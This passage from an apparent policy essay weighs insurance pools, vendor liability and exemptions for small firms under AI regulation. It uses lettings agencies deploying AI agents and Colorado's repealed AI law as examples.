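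The results of an insured pool vary the most, because they depend on what the insurer requires. If every agency pays the same premium regardless of its conduct, victims are compensated but the premium gives agencies no reason to take precautions. An insurer that charges less for a product with monitoring and a payment cap can get agencies to adopt many of the safeguards a regulator would require. Letting agents in England already have to join a scheme that repays landlords and tenants if an agent misappropriates their money, and the government could perhaps set up AI cover in a similar way. An AI pool would need outside support for a failure that hits every member at once, such as the backing the British Treasury gives Pool Re, through which insurers share terrorism losses.

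If the numbers are roughly like these, the shared rule with compulsory insurance for vendors looks best for small deployers. The vendor would have a reason to monitor the agent, its insurer could check that it did, and the agency would still lose something if it gave the agent full access to the rent account. Banks and other firms that adapt their own agents could keep most of the liability, since they can pay and they control much more of the system.

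### Whether to exempt small firms

The case for an exemption starts with fixed costs, which burden small firms in legal compliance as they do in oversight. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes concerns that Colorado's original law would impose significant costs and technology companies' warnings that it would drive business away. Supporters can also use Shavell's argument. If a firm has too little money for liability to make it careful, the law may bankrupt it without preventing any harm.

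The objection to exempting small firms is that a tenant's loss is the same whatever the size of the agency. An exemption therefore removes legal protection where oversight is often weakest. In the earlier example of 1,000 late adopters and one large early adopter, the late adopters accounted for 8,000 of the 8,100 uncaught failures, so a law that exempted them would have covered only 100. Those numbers were invented, but most firms are small, so any generous threshold will exempt most of them.

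Supporters could reply that each small firm does little harm, and that a regulator should spend its time on firms where one investigation can protect thousands of people. This is a sensible way to plan inspections, but a much weaker reason to deny compensation to someone a small firm has harmed, because that person's loss is no smaller when there are few other victims.

Opponents also worry that exemptions weaken the vendor's duties. Colorado requires developers to give each deployer the information it needs to comply. If small deployers had nothing to comply with, vendors would have less reason to write instructions that a small firm could use.

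The number of employees is a poor measure of risk. A lettings agency of 12 might use AI to screen 5,000 applicants a year, while a building firm of 200 might use it only to draft emails. Headcount may become even less useful as AI agents take over office work, since a firm could handle far more customers without hiring anyone. Headcount thresholds also give firms a reason to stay small. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found that an unusually large number of French firms stopped just short of 50 employees, where many labour regulations begin.

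Exempting small firms from some duties makes more sense than exempting them from the whole law. An agency with 12 staff could be excused from running a risk committee, an annual assessment or its own red-teaming, because it would do these badly. It can still limit what an AI agent may spend, tell applicants that it uses AI, and let people appeal. These duties cost so little that even a firm with few assets has some reason to carry them out.

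Colorado passed an AI law that would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from having their own risk-management programme or impact assessment, as long as they used the system as the developer intended, didn't train it on their own data, and gave consumers access to the developer's assessment. They would still have had a duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, so nobody learned whether small firms would have met those conditions.
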